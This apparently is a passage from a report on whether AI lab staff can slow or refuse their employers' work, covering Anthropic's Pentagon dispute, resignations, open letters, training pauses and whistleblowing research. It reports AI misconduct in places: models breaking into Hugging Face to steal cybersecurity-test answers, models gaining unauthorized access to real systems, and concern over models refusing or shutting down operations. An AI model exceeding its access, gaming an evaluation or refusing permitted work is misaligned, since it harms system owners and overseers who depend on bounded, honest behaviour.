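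Officials also worried that a commander could not sensibly depend on a company answering the phone during a battle. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. Defense News reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

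Anthropic accepted part of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. Anthropic also had no technical way to shut down a model it had delivered, although the model might still refuse some requests because of its training.

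The democratic argument is also weaker where elected lawmakers haven't yet considered what AI makes possible. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that agencies may lawfully buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. Congress never voted for that result, but under "any lawful use" terms, executive branch officials decide how far to take such analysis until Congress acts.

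Hegseth's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from a company that accepts its terms. It is a much weaker reason for trying to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, including on civilian work. Elected officials can also look elsewhere when someone declines to sell or build something, and in this case several other companies were willing.

### How pressure on a company reaches its staff

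Anthropic's executives decided to refuse, so the refusal is not evidence that AI researchers can overrule their employers. The company went to court with a large legal budget and a First Amendment claim against the government. A researcher at Google or Anthropic who objects to work the company accepts has no such claim against the company. By January 2026, Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, and an employee who opposed those uses would have been in much the same position as Turner.

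The government's actions still affected staff throughout the industry because, in Gehlbach's terms, they raised what a company would lose by giving in to its staff. In 2018 Google lost one contract and some future business by giving in. After February 2026 any company that refused military work also risked a government-wide ban and the loss of customers that worked for the military. Employees therefore needed a far stronger threat to achieve the same result, even though their contracts and legal rights had not changed and the government did not own shares in Google.

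Lin's injunction limited the pressure on Anthropic by sparing it most of the expected losses, and the Pentagon's own lawyers noted that the company's valuation had risen. Agencies also wanted its newest model, Mythos. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it in April, while the government was still defending the ban in court. Being hard to replace gave Anthropic some protection, as it had for some Manhattan Project scientists while their work was urgent. A smaller lab with a weaker model might not have survived the same treatment long enough to win in court.

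The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to perform contracts needed for national defense, but it expressly excludes contracts of employment. If Hegseth had successfully used it against Anthropic, the company's executives could no longer have refused, but its engineers could still have quit. Even a mass resignation would have withheld only their work on the next model. The military could have kept using the Claude models it already had, because a delivered model keeps working without the people who built it.

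## Case records: AI company staff against the pace of development, 2020 to 2026

Staff who think AI itself is becoming too dangerous want their employer to slow its main business, which is a larger concession than giving up a military contract. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for a slowdown by resigning, going public and signing joint letters. OpenAI's staff also forced the company to reverse one of its most important decisions, but in that case they weren't asking it to slow development.

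### Leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left at the end of 2020. Several senior colleagues left too, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. They had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop powerful AI safely. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people who disagree should leave with colleagues they trust and pursue their own vision.

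Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic's founders hoped to make the whole industry safer by running a careful company that would publish its safety methods, attract the best staff and push its rivals to match it. Some of that pressure comes from recruits. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always take more interest in those practices afterward.

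Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy tying further development to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months.

Anthropic weakened its promises as it became a leading competitor. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, accuses Anthropic of having "largely initiated" the race toward AI that improves itself. Coxon also believes competition from Anthropic made OpenAI drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator (Slashdot, *AI Insiders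 Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, uses the term "moral debt" for the reasoning of AI companies that build up power by developing a technology they consider dangerous and promise to use that power for good later. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees, adds that a company can keep postponing the good it promised as long as it has competitors.

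There is no sign that the departure of Anthropic's founders slowed OpenAI, though nobody can know how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic. Their departure also gave the field another frontier developer. The founders lost little by leaving in the long run, since Amodei is now a billionaire. OpenAI's leaders had certainly heard their objections, although outsiders learned few details at the time.

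### OpenAI's staff bring back Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The board's duty was to the mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, not to investors. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the staff almost no details.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

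About 91 percent of the staff had signed, compared with nearly 5 percent at Google over Project Maven. The threat was unusually credible because another employer was ready to hire the signers for the same work with the same colleagues. Many had also been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that some employees had also feared retaliation if he came back and they had not supported him.

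The directors never told OpenAI's staff that they had to choose between Altman and caution, so the fact that 700 people backed Altman does not show that they knowingly chose speed over safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the loss of trust and the concerns about safety overlap.

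Even so, the staff's power was decisive, and they used it to defeat the board, the only body inside OpenAI that could have ordered a halt. Employees who wanted to slow AI down would find it much harder to make the same threat to leave. No company has a commercial reason to offer 700 researchers jobs doing less AI research, and if they took ordinary jobs at a rival, they would continue the work they had wanted to slow. Staff in a single national project would have no domestic rival to join.

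### The 2024 resignations

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

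OpenAI dissolved the team. On 28 May it created a new safety committee, led by directors including Altman, and announced in the same post that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The resignations therefore prompted a change in how OpenAI organized its safety work but did not delay the next training run. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

Kokotajlo had resigned that April after trying to change the company from inside. According to 不懂经, he found OpenAI's leaders very good at listening to everyone, agreeing with them, and then doing nothing. Objectors find this hard to deal with because their concerns reach the right people and nobody punishes them for speaking, yet the plans stay the same.

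In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He says the company then gave him a formal warning, and cited the memo when it fired him in April 2024. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information by sharing a document with outside researchers, and denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but even by his own account he was free to describe the dispute publicly within weeks.

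### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. The agreements had kept some former employees quiet. They also barred signers from mentioning them, so the public could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had signed.

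Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. The day after Piper's article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises or cancel vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

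The people who objected clearly succeeded, and quickly. They had publicity and documents, and the threat had become an embarrassment to a company that was trying to recruit. The concession was also easy to make, because OpenAI could give up a way to silence former employees without having to change its models.

### "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that while governments were not holding AI companies to account, insiders were among the few people who could. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that the signatories said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns outside the companies.

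The signers asked companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff criticize the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who share confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed

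The signers did not ask anyone to slow down. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which suggests they still feared retaliation two weeks after the company had given up its exit agreements. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and was proud of its safety record. California's SB 53 later gave the signers part of what they wanted, an anonymous internal channel. Companies have shown much less interest in the fourth commitment, which would limit their control over confidential information.

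### "Pacing the Frontier"

By July 2026, many of the executives had concerns too. That month OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems.

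On 28 July employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduces its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers say leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, and warn that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

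A copy of the signatory list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Amodei, Sutskever, Leike, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The researcher Andrew Trask compared an early count with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn.

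| Company | Signers in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The signers did not ask any company to slow down, propose a level of danger at which companies should stop, or threaten to quit or refuse work. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Mowshowitz thinks the statement succeeded because of this restraint, which let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether the time to act has come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signers of playing down the danger. He said that engineers who disagreed this much about whether a bridge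 would collapse would close it at once.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore a poor test of whether staff can make an employer do something it doesn't want to do. Most signers probably took little risk, though nearly a quarter of those on the saved list withheld their names.

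The signers sensibly directed their request to government. In the delay model, a halt at all leading firms achieves much more than a halt at one, but companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law. Only governments can readily solve both problems. However, the request made no use of the signers' leverage as employees, because an engineer who threatens to quit puts pressure on a company but hardly any on the White House.

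### Coxon resigns

Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful. He added that a solution might require sacrifices, "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

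According to the account that 不懂经 relays, he had decided to leave after discussing the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. Some people in those conversations no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation. In Slashdot's similar summary, he and the company's leaders disagreed about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to racing.

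The financial cost was limited. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He kept his equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about what competition would make it do later. His warning was about where the race was heading, and he did not report any misconduct.

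Coxon's first post had 169 million views within days, compared with 6 million for Leike's in 2024, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Paddo attributes the difference to colleagues who stayed at the labs and publicly agreed with Coxon. That is probably part of the explanation, but the summer's hacking incidents had already put the subject in the news, and the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted.

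Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that staff there believe AI could kill everyone. He said the company had no plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Drake Thomas, also on Anthropic's safety staff, said he would give up his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival.

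Neither Hubinger nor Marks is known to have suffered for this. Their openness is hard to imagine at OpenAI in early 2024, let alone at Los Alamos. But if Marks is right about senior staff, lab leaders share the fear and keep building because they expect someone worse to do it otherwise. That weakens the idea that labs race ahead because their leaders haven't heard the warnings.

Coxon asked researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Dozens of people in the industry publicly supported him, but no group of them is known to have stopped work or resigned together. Staff told CNN that speaking up had become urgent because they might lose their leverage to AI.

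### Replies from Anthropic and Washington

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But he ruled out the measure Coxon had suggested, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

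He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic countries would set common limits on the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once and has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX's AI business, also agreed to that step.

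The timing is weak evidence that Coxon prompted the proposal. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause, and Amodei had signed the July statement. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace: the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He did not mention pressure from his staff. Coxon probably gave the proposal a larger audience.

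Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies should set their own speed, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also gives a reason to doubt OpenAI's calls for restraint. It reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said the company was working to weaken state bills that would require outside audits while its leaders were making those calls.

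The federal government gave the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" little of what they wanted. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to suspend AI development until Congress had created a federal regulator, but it had not become law by early December. The White House did agree with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a small part of the international system the signers had asked for but does not slow development.

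Staff at a private lab who disagree with Treasury Secretary Bessent's answer can still try to persuade their own executives, and in 2026 many of those executives agreed with them. If the government had owned the labs, the staff's own employer would have refused to pause.

### Whether any training run stopped

Frontier training stopped in 2026, but only for short periods. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

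| What stopped or waited | For how long | Reason given | Evidence that staff caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of OpenAI's latest models | Two weeks in August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Disputed; see below |
| Some of Anthropic's model tests and, by one account, training | Not public | Its own models' unauthorized access | Disputed; see below |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | Security and alignment | None public |
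| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Several weeks in mid-2026 | Federal export controls | None |

The attack was probably the main cause of the summer pauses, and staff concern at most a secondary one. The best public evidence that objections affected a training run comes from Nolan, who writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training "partly in response to this", in a passage about growing alarm among researchers and the July statement. But Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes the pauses only as a halt to some evaluations while the companies added safeguards. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and the day after the statement appeared, Mowshowitz was already citing a podcast in which Altman discussed a partial halt.

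OpenAI also locked away the unreleased model involved in the attack. But on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, which is the best model it has since released to the public.

Anthropic's delay is the most substantial change so far. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At the doubled pace METR estimated, six weeks could bring about as much progress as 12 weeks did a year earlier. That is an upper limit on the delay's effect, because the company postponed only pretraining and could continue its other research.

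As in the delay model, the frontier is delayed by at most Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor. Investors did not seem worried about the company losing that lead. Its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Two weeks is short, but the rule applies to the process that frightened Coxon. In September, Paddo had fairly written that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", but that is no longer quite true. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's staff pushed for these measures, and Amodei presented them as the company's own choice.

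No public evidence shows that staff objections alone stopped, shortened or canceled a frontier training run. Such objections may have encouraged pauses that a security incident or an executive's judgment would have produced anyway. Officials intervened more clearly against executives' wishes in 2026, but their orders limited who could use finished models and did not stop the companies from training new ones.

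### What a classified program would have hidden

Most of this record would not exist if the same people had worked on a secret government project. Officials could have classified the attack on Hugging Face, how fast AI was improving itself, and the plans for the next model. Hubinger and Marks would then have risked prosecution by discussing these publicly. Hugging Face would still have noticed the break-in, but it might never have learned who was responsible.

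A scientist with a security clearance could still have resigned and said that AI might kill everyone, much as Parnas publicly explained why he thought missile defense software would fail. Coxon's posts contained few technical details, so censors might have found little to remove. Secrecy would have limited the reaction more than the posts themselves. Readers took Coxon seriously partly because senior colleagues confirmed what he said, Anthropic's chief executive answered him, and both companies had already published accounts of their models' misbehavior. If a scientist had resigned from a secret project, former colleagues couldn't have replied, and readers would have had to decide whether to believe one person.

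## Surveys and experiments on who objects and what follows

Case records mostly describe people who became known for objecting. Surveys also include people who complained only within their organization and people who saw something wrong and kept quiet. The large American surveys don't separate weapons scientists or AI researchers from other respondents, and most of what respondents saw was waste, lying or bullying. These surveys are still the best evidence on whether public employees speak up more often than private ones, and whether they suffer more for it.

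### What federal employees report

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares two surveys of randomly chosen federal employees. About 13,400 people answered in 1992 and about 42,000 in 2010. The board asked whether they had personally seen or had direct evidence of "illegal or wasteful activities" in their agency during the past 12 months. In 2010, 11 percent said yes, down from 18 percent in 1992.

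Of those who said yes in 2010, 65 percent had reported the problem. That figure overstates how often managers heard about it, because the board also counted telling friends, relatives and coworkers as reporting. A third of the witnesses had told their immediate supervisor, and a fifth had told a higher-level one. Only 5 percent had gone to an inspector general, 2 percent to Congress and 0.6 percent to the news media.

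Among people who reported a problem in 2010 and whose agency knew they had reported it, about 36 percent said managers had punished or threatened them for it. But most people who reported a problem were not identified. If managers punished or threatened only those they could identify, they did so to about 15 percent of everyone who reported a problem.

The roughly 400 people who described reprisals or threats mostly suffered harm that a court would find hard to undo. Colleagues or managers had shunned 64 percent of them, and half had received a poor performance appraisal. Nine percent said their agency had fired them, which puzzled the board, since people who lose their jobs normally drop out of the sample. The survey therefore misses many of those who were fired, along with those who resigned.

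The board also asked what would encourage people to report. Ninety-one percent said a possible danger to lives would be very important, compared with 59 percent for protection from reprisal and 7 percent for a cash award. This is encouraging for the prospect of researchers speaking up about dangerous AI, but the answers concerned a hypothetical case. Fewer than 5 percent of witnesses named a danger to health or safety as the most serious problem they had seen, while 39 percent named a badly managed program.

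These rates change a good deal over time. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 1983 survey, 69 percent of employees who knew of misconduct did not report it, most often because they thought nothing would be done, according to GAO. The board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that the share of all federal respondents who had experienced or seen retaliation against a whistleblower rose from 8 percent in 2010 to 14 percent in 2016, then fell to 6.5 percent in 2021. The government owned the agencies throughout, so ownership does not explain those changes.

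### Government and business compared

The fairest comparison of the two sectors dates from the summer of 2007. The Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit later known as the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, telephoned 3,452 American employees in government, business and nonprofits. Its *National Government Ethics Survey* (2008) covers the 774 who worked for federal, state or local government, and its *2007 National Business Ethics Survey* (2007) covers nearly 2,000 business employees.

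In the past year, 57 percent of government employees had seen at least one of 18 kinds of misconduct, the same share as at publicly traded companies. But 70 percent of the government witnesses had reported it to management, compared with 58 percent in business, according to a later chart by the Ethics Resource Center (2010). Among those who reported it, 17 percent in government and about 12 percent in business said they had suffered retaliation.

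Federal employees did better than government employees as a whole. About 75 percent of federal witnesses reported what they saw, and 11 percent of those who reported faced retaliation. These figures are based on very few people. If a third of the government sample was federal, only about 100 federal employees had reported anything, and about 11 of them had faced retaliation. On these numbers, federal staff were more willing to report than business staff and faced about the same risk of retaliation.

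That difference in willingness may have been temporary. Reporting in business rose to 63 percent in 2009 and 65 percent in 2011, according to the Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012). The difference could also reflect office procedures more than job security. Federal employees were more likely than state or local ones to have a full ethics program, and the center found that reporting was more common where programs were good.

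A later survey makes public employment look worse. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey 2016* used online panels of about 1,000 employees in each of 13 countries. In the median country, 41 percent of public employees who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 33 percent in the private sector. Germany showed the reverse, with 17 percent in the public sector and 55 percent in the private. The German result could easily be due to chance, because only about 200 of the Germans worked in public administration and only those who had seen and reported misconduct could answer.

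| Survey | Respondents | Witnesses who reported | Reporters who met retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | About 42,000 federal employees | 65%, including to friends and coworkers | About 36% of those identified, including threats |
| Ethics Resource Center, 2007, government | 774 US employees | 70% | 17% |
| Ethics Resource Center, 2007, federal only | Part of the 774 | About 75% | 11% |
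| Ethics Resource Center, 2007, business | Nearly 2,000 US employees | 58% | About 12% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2015, public sector | 13 countries | Not split here | 41% (median country) |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2015, private sector | 13 countries | Not split here | 33% (median country) |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023, business | 2,845 US employees | 64% | 49% |

The last row comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024). Its 49 percent is hard to compare with the federal 11 percent because the surveys were 16 years apart and the later one counted being ignored by coworkers as retaliation. The initiative's rate for businesses also varies widely, from 66 percent in 2020 to 49 percent three years later.

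In 2016 the initiative warned that its new surveys were not comparable with its old ones. Two years later it compared them itself, announcing in the release PR Newswire carried as *Global Workplace Survey* that retaliation in the United States had doubled since 2013, to 44 percent. All these figures also depend on employees' own view of why something happened to them, which the initiative acknowledges it cannot check.

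The sectors can therefore be compared only within a single survey. The 2007 results suggest that public employees report somewhat more, and the evidence on retaliation is mixed. Both results provide little evidence about a classified AI project. The Merit Systems Protection Board drew its sample from federal personnel records, which omit the contractor staff who do most of the work at weapons laboratories.

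In the 2015 survey, employees of acquired organizations were far more likely to feel pressured to break rules and to suffer retaliation for reporting. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative called recently acquired organizations the greatest single area of risk. The acquisitions may not have caused these problems, since troubled companies may be more likely to be bought. But nationalizing an AI company would also bring new bosses and uncertain jobs, and researchers might find it hardest to object in the first year or two.

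### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Surveys provide little information about people who took a serious complaint outside their organization. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020. Thirteen involved government bodies, 16 companies and one a nonprofit. Three concerned the National Security Agency.

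For each case they filled in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. They gave a range where these sources lacked information, so "57–67 percent" means that 17 people certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have.

| What happened | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Damage to the person's career | 43–57% |
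| Little or no effect on the career | 23–40% |
| A better career afterward | 17–30% |

At least 87 percent of those who came forward seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had some hope of money. At least 47 percent had to overcome the disapproval of people around them, 43 percent had to overcome fear of retaliation, and 40 percent had to overcome doubt that anyone would act. Half first reported the problem inside their organization, but by their last report at least 83 percent had gone to an outsider.

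Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only disclosures that succeeded and were famous enough to make a list. It omits people whose managers fixed the problem quietly and people who gave up after a first warning had no effect. The retaliation rate is therefore probably too high for objectors in general, and the study is better evidence on motives than on risk. The paper doesn't report separate rates for government and business, and comparing 13 cases with 16 would reveal only a very large difference.

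The cases also mostly involved provable wrongdoing, such as fraud or safety violations. Jacob Coxon alleged no misconduct, so his case would fit the sample badly.

### What AI researchers said they would do

In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and they published the results in 2021. Opposition depended heavily on the kind of military work. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for military surveillance and 6 percent for logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organization decided to build such weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly.

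Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found less hostility when it asked about the Pentagon in general. About three-quarters of the 160 American AI professionals it surveyed for a 2020 report were positive or neutral about working on projects the Defense Department funded. The two results are compatible, since someone can be happy to improve military supply chains and still refuse to build a weapon that chooses its own targets. Only about one in six of the researchers Zhang's team contacted replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

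Both surveys predate ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and the contracts of 2026. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked staff at the frontier labs the same questions, but their actions can be compared with the earlier answers. About a dozen people resigned from Google over Project Maven and a few over its 2026 contract, far fewer than 31 percent of its researchers. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google never announced that it was building an autonomous weapon, and most staff could tell themselves that their own work was unrelated to one.

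A Dutch experiment shows how large the gap can be between what people say they would do and what people do. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) asked 149 students in Amsterdam to write a message persuading others to join a plainly harmful study. The students could refuse, and could also report the researcher to an ethics committee. When the team described the situation to 138 other students, 65 percent predicted that they would report the researcher and 4 percent that they would write the message. Among those who faced the choice, 9 percent reported the researcher and 77 percent wrote the message.

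People may misjudge their own fear just as badly. Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026) found that a third of more than 1,000 Americans said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting a problem at work. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject. The Dutch result suggests that more people than that would stay silent, some of them out of habit or politeness.

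### When colleagues refuse

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told men from around New Haven to give another person electric shocks of increasing strength, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In his standard version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts. In another version, each man worked beside two actors posing as fellow volunteers. One actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210. The experimenter then told the real volunteer to continue alone, and 4 of 40 continued to 450 volts.

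Milgram also ran a version in which someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer did a supporting task, such as reading out the questions. Of 40 volunteers, 37 stayed until the end. Much of the work on a frontier model resembles that supporting task. An engineer at Google or a national laboratory who makes training more efficient, for example, never operates the finished system.

Secrecy matters more for the other result, because people can copy a refusal only if they know about it. Rotblat's colleagues did not know that he was refusing, while staff at private labs could read Coxon's reasons within minutes. But a company can also hide dissent, as Google did when it closed internal mailing lists, and scientists in the same secret building can still see a colleague walk out. The experiment therefore suggests that refusals spread more easily in workplaces where they are visible, so private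 labs have an advantage only while staff can see each other's refusals.

Seeing one person refuse may not be enough to make others refuse. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiments that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of the people who acted alone, 70 percent were ready to go further, compared with 63 percent of those who first saw one other person refuse, a difference that chance could easily explain. This doesn't necessarily contradict Milgram's result, because Burger used one refuser instead of two and ended the session much earlier.

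Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often departed from the script to press people harder. A later analysis by Perry and colleagues found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so some of those who obeyed may have done so because they doubted the shocks were real. Milgram's volunteers could also leave without losing a job, a visa or shares. Researchers who refuse to work on a training run risk more, but they have weeks to think and friends to consult.

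### One willing person is enough

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020) studied what happens when responsibility is spread over a group. Each participant could either take €10, knowing that the researchers would then kill a mouse, or give up the money to save it. Some people decided alone. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. People were more likely to take the money in groups than alone, mainly because they thought their own refusal was unlikely to matter. They found the same pattern in a second experiment that used donations to charity.

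The effect on the outcome is bigger than the effect on any one person. In an earlier study by Falk and Szech with the same choice, 46 percent of people who decided alone took the €10. If eight people each independently had a 54 percent chance of refusing, at least one would refuse more than 99 percent of the time, which would prevent the harm if it required all eight to agree. If a single yes were enough to cause the harm, all eight would have to refuse to prevent it, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

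When firms compete, a dangerous system gets built if any one of them goes ahead. A single state project could need every team's cooperation, if each team does something that no other team can do. In theory this gives state researchers far more power to stop the work, but managers can replace a team that refuses, and compartmentalization leaves many teams without the information that would make them want to refuse.

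The stakes in this experiment were a small sum and the life of a mouse that a laboratory no longer needed. The participants were strangers who could not talk to each other, while researchers at rival AI labs know each other and have signed joint letters. This difference matters a great deal because the group's problem was that its members could not count on one another.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

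Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse that a harmful deal will happen anyway. Participants could take a selfish action at someone else's expense. In some versions a refusal ended the matter, and in others another participant could then take the same action. Knowing that someone else could take the action made participants more likely to take it themselves, but only where there was no shared norm that it was immoral.

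This would help explain why staff have found some causes easier to pursue than others. Most researchers in Zhang's survey thought it wrong to build lethal autonomous weapons, so the argument that OpenAI will build them if they don't may not persuade them. There is less agreement on how fast to develop AI, and many worried employees at Anthropic stay because they accept something like the company's argument about less cautious rivals.

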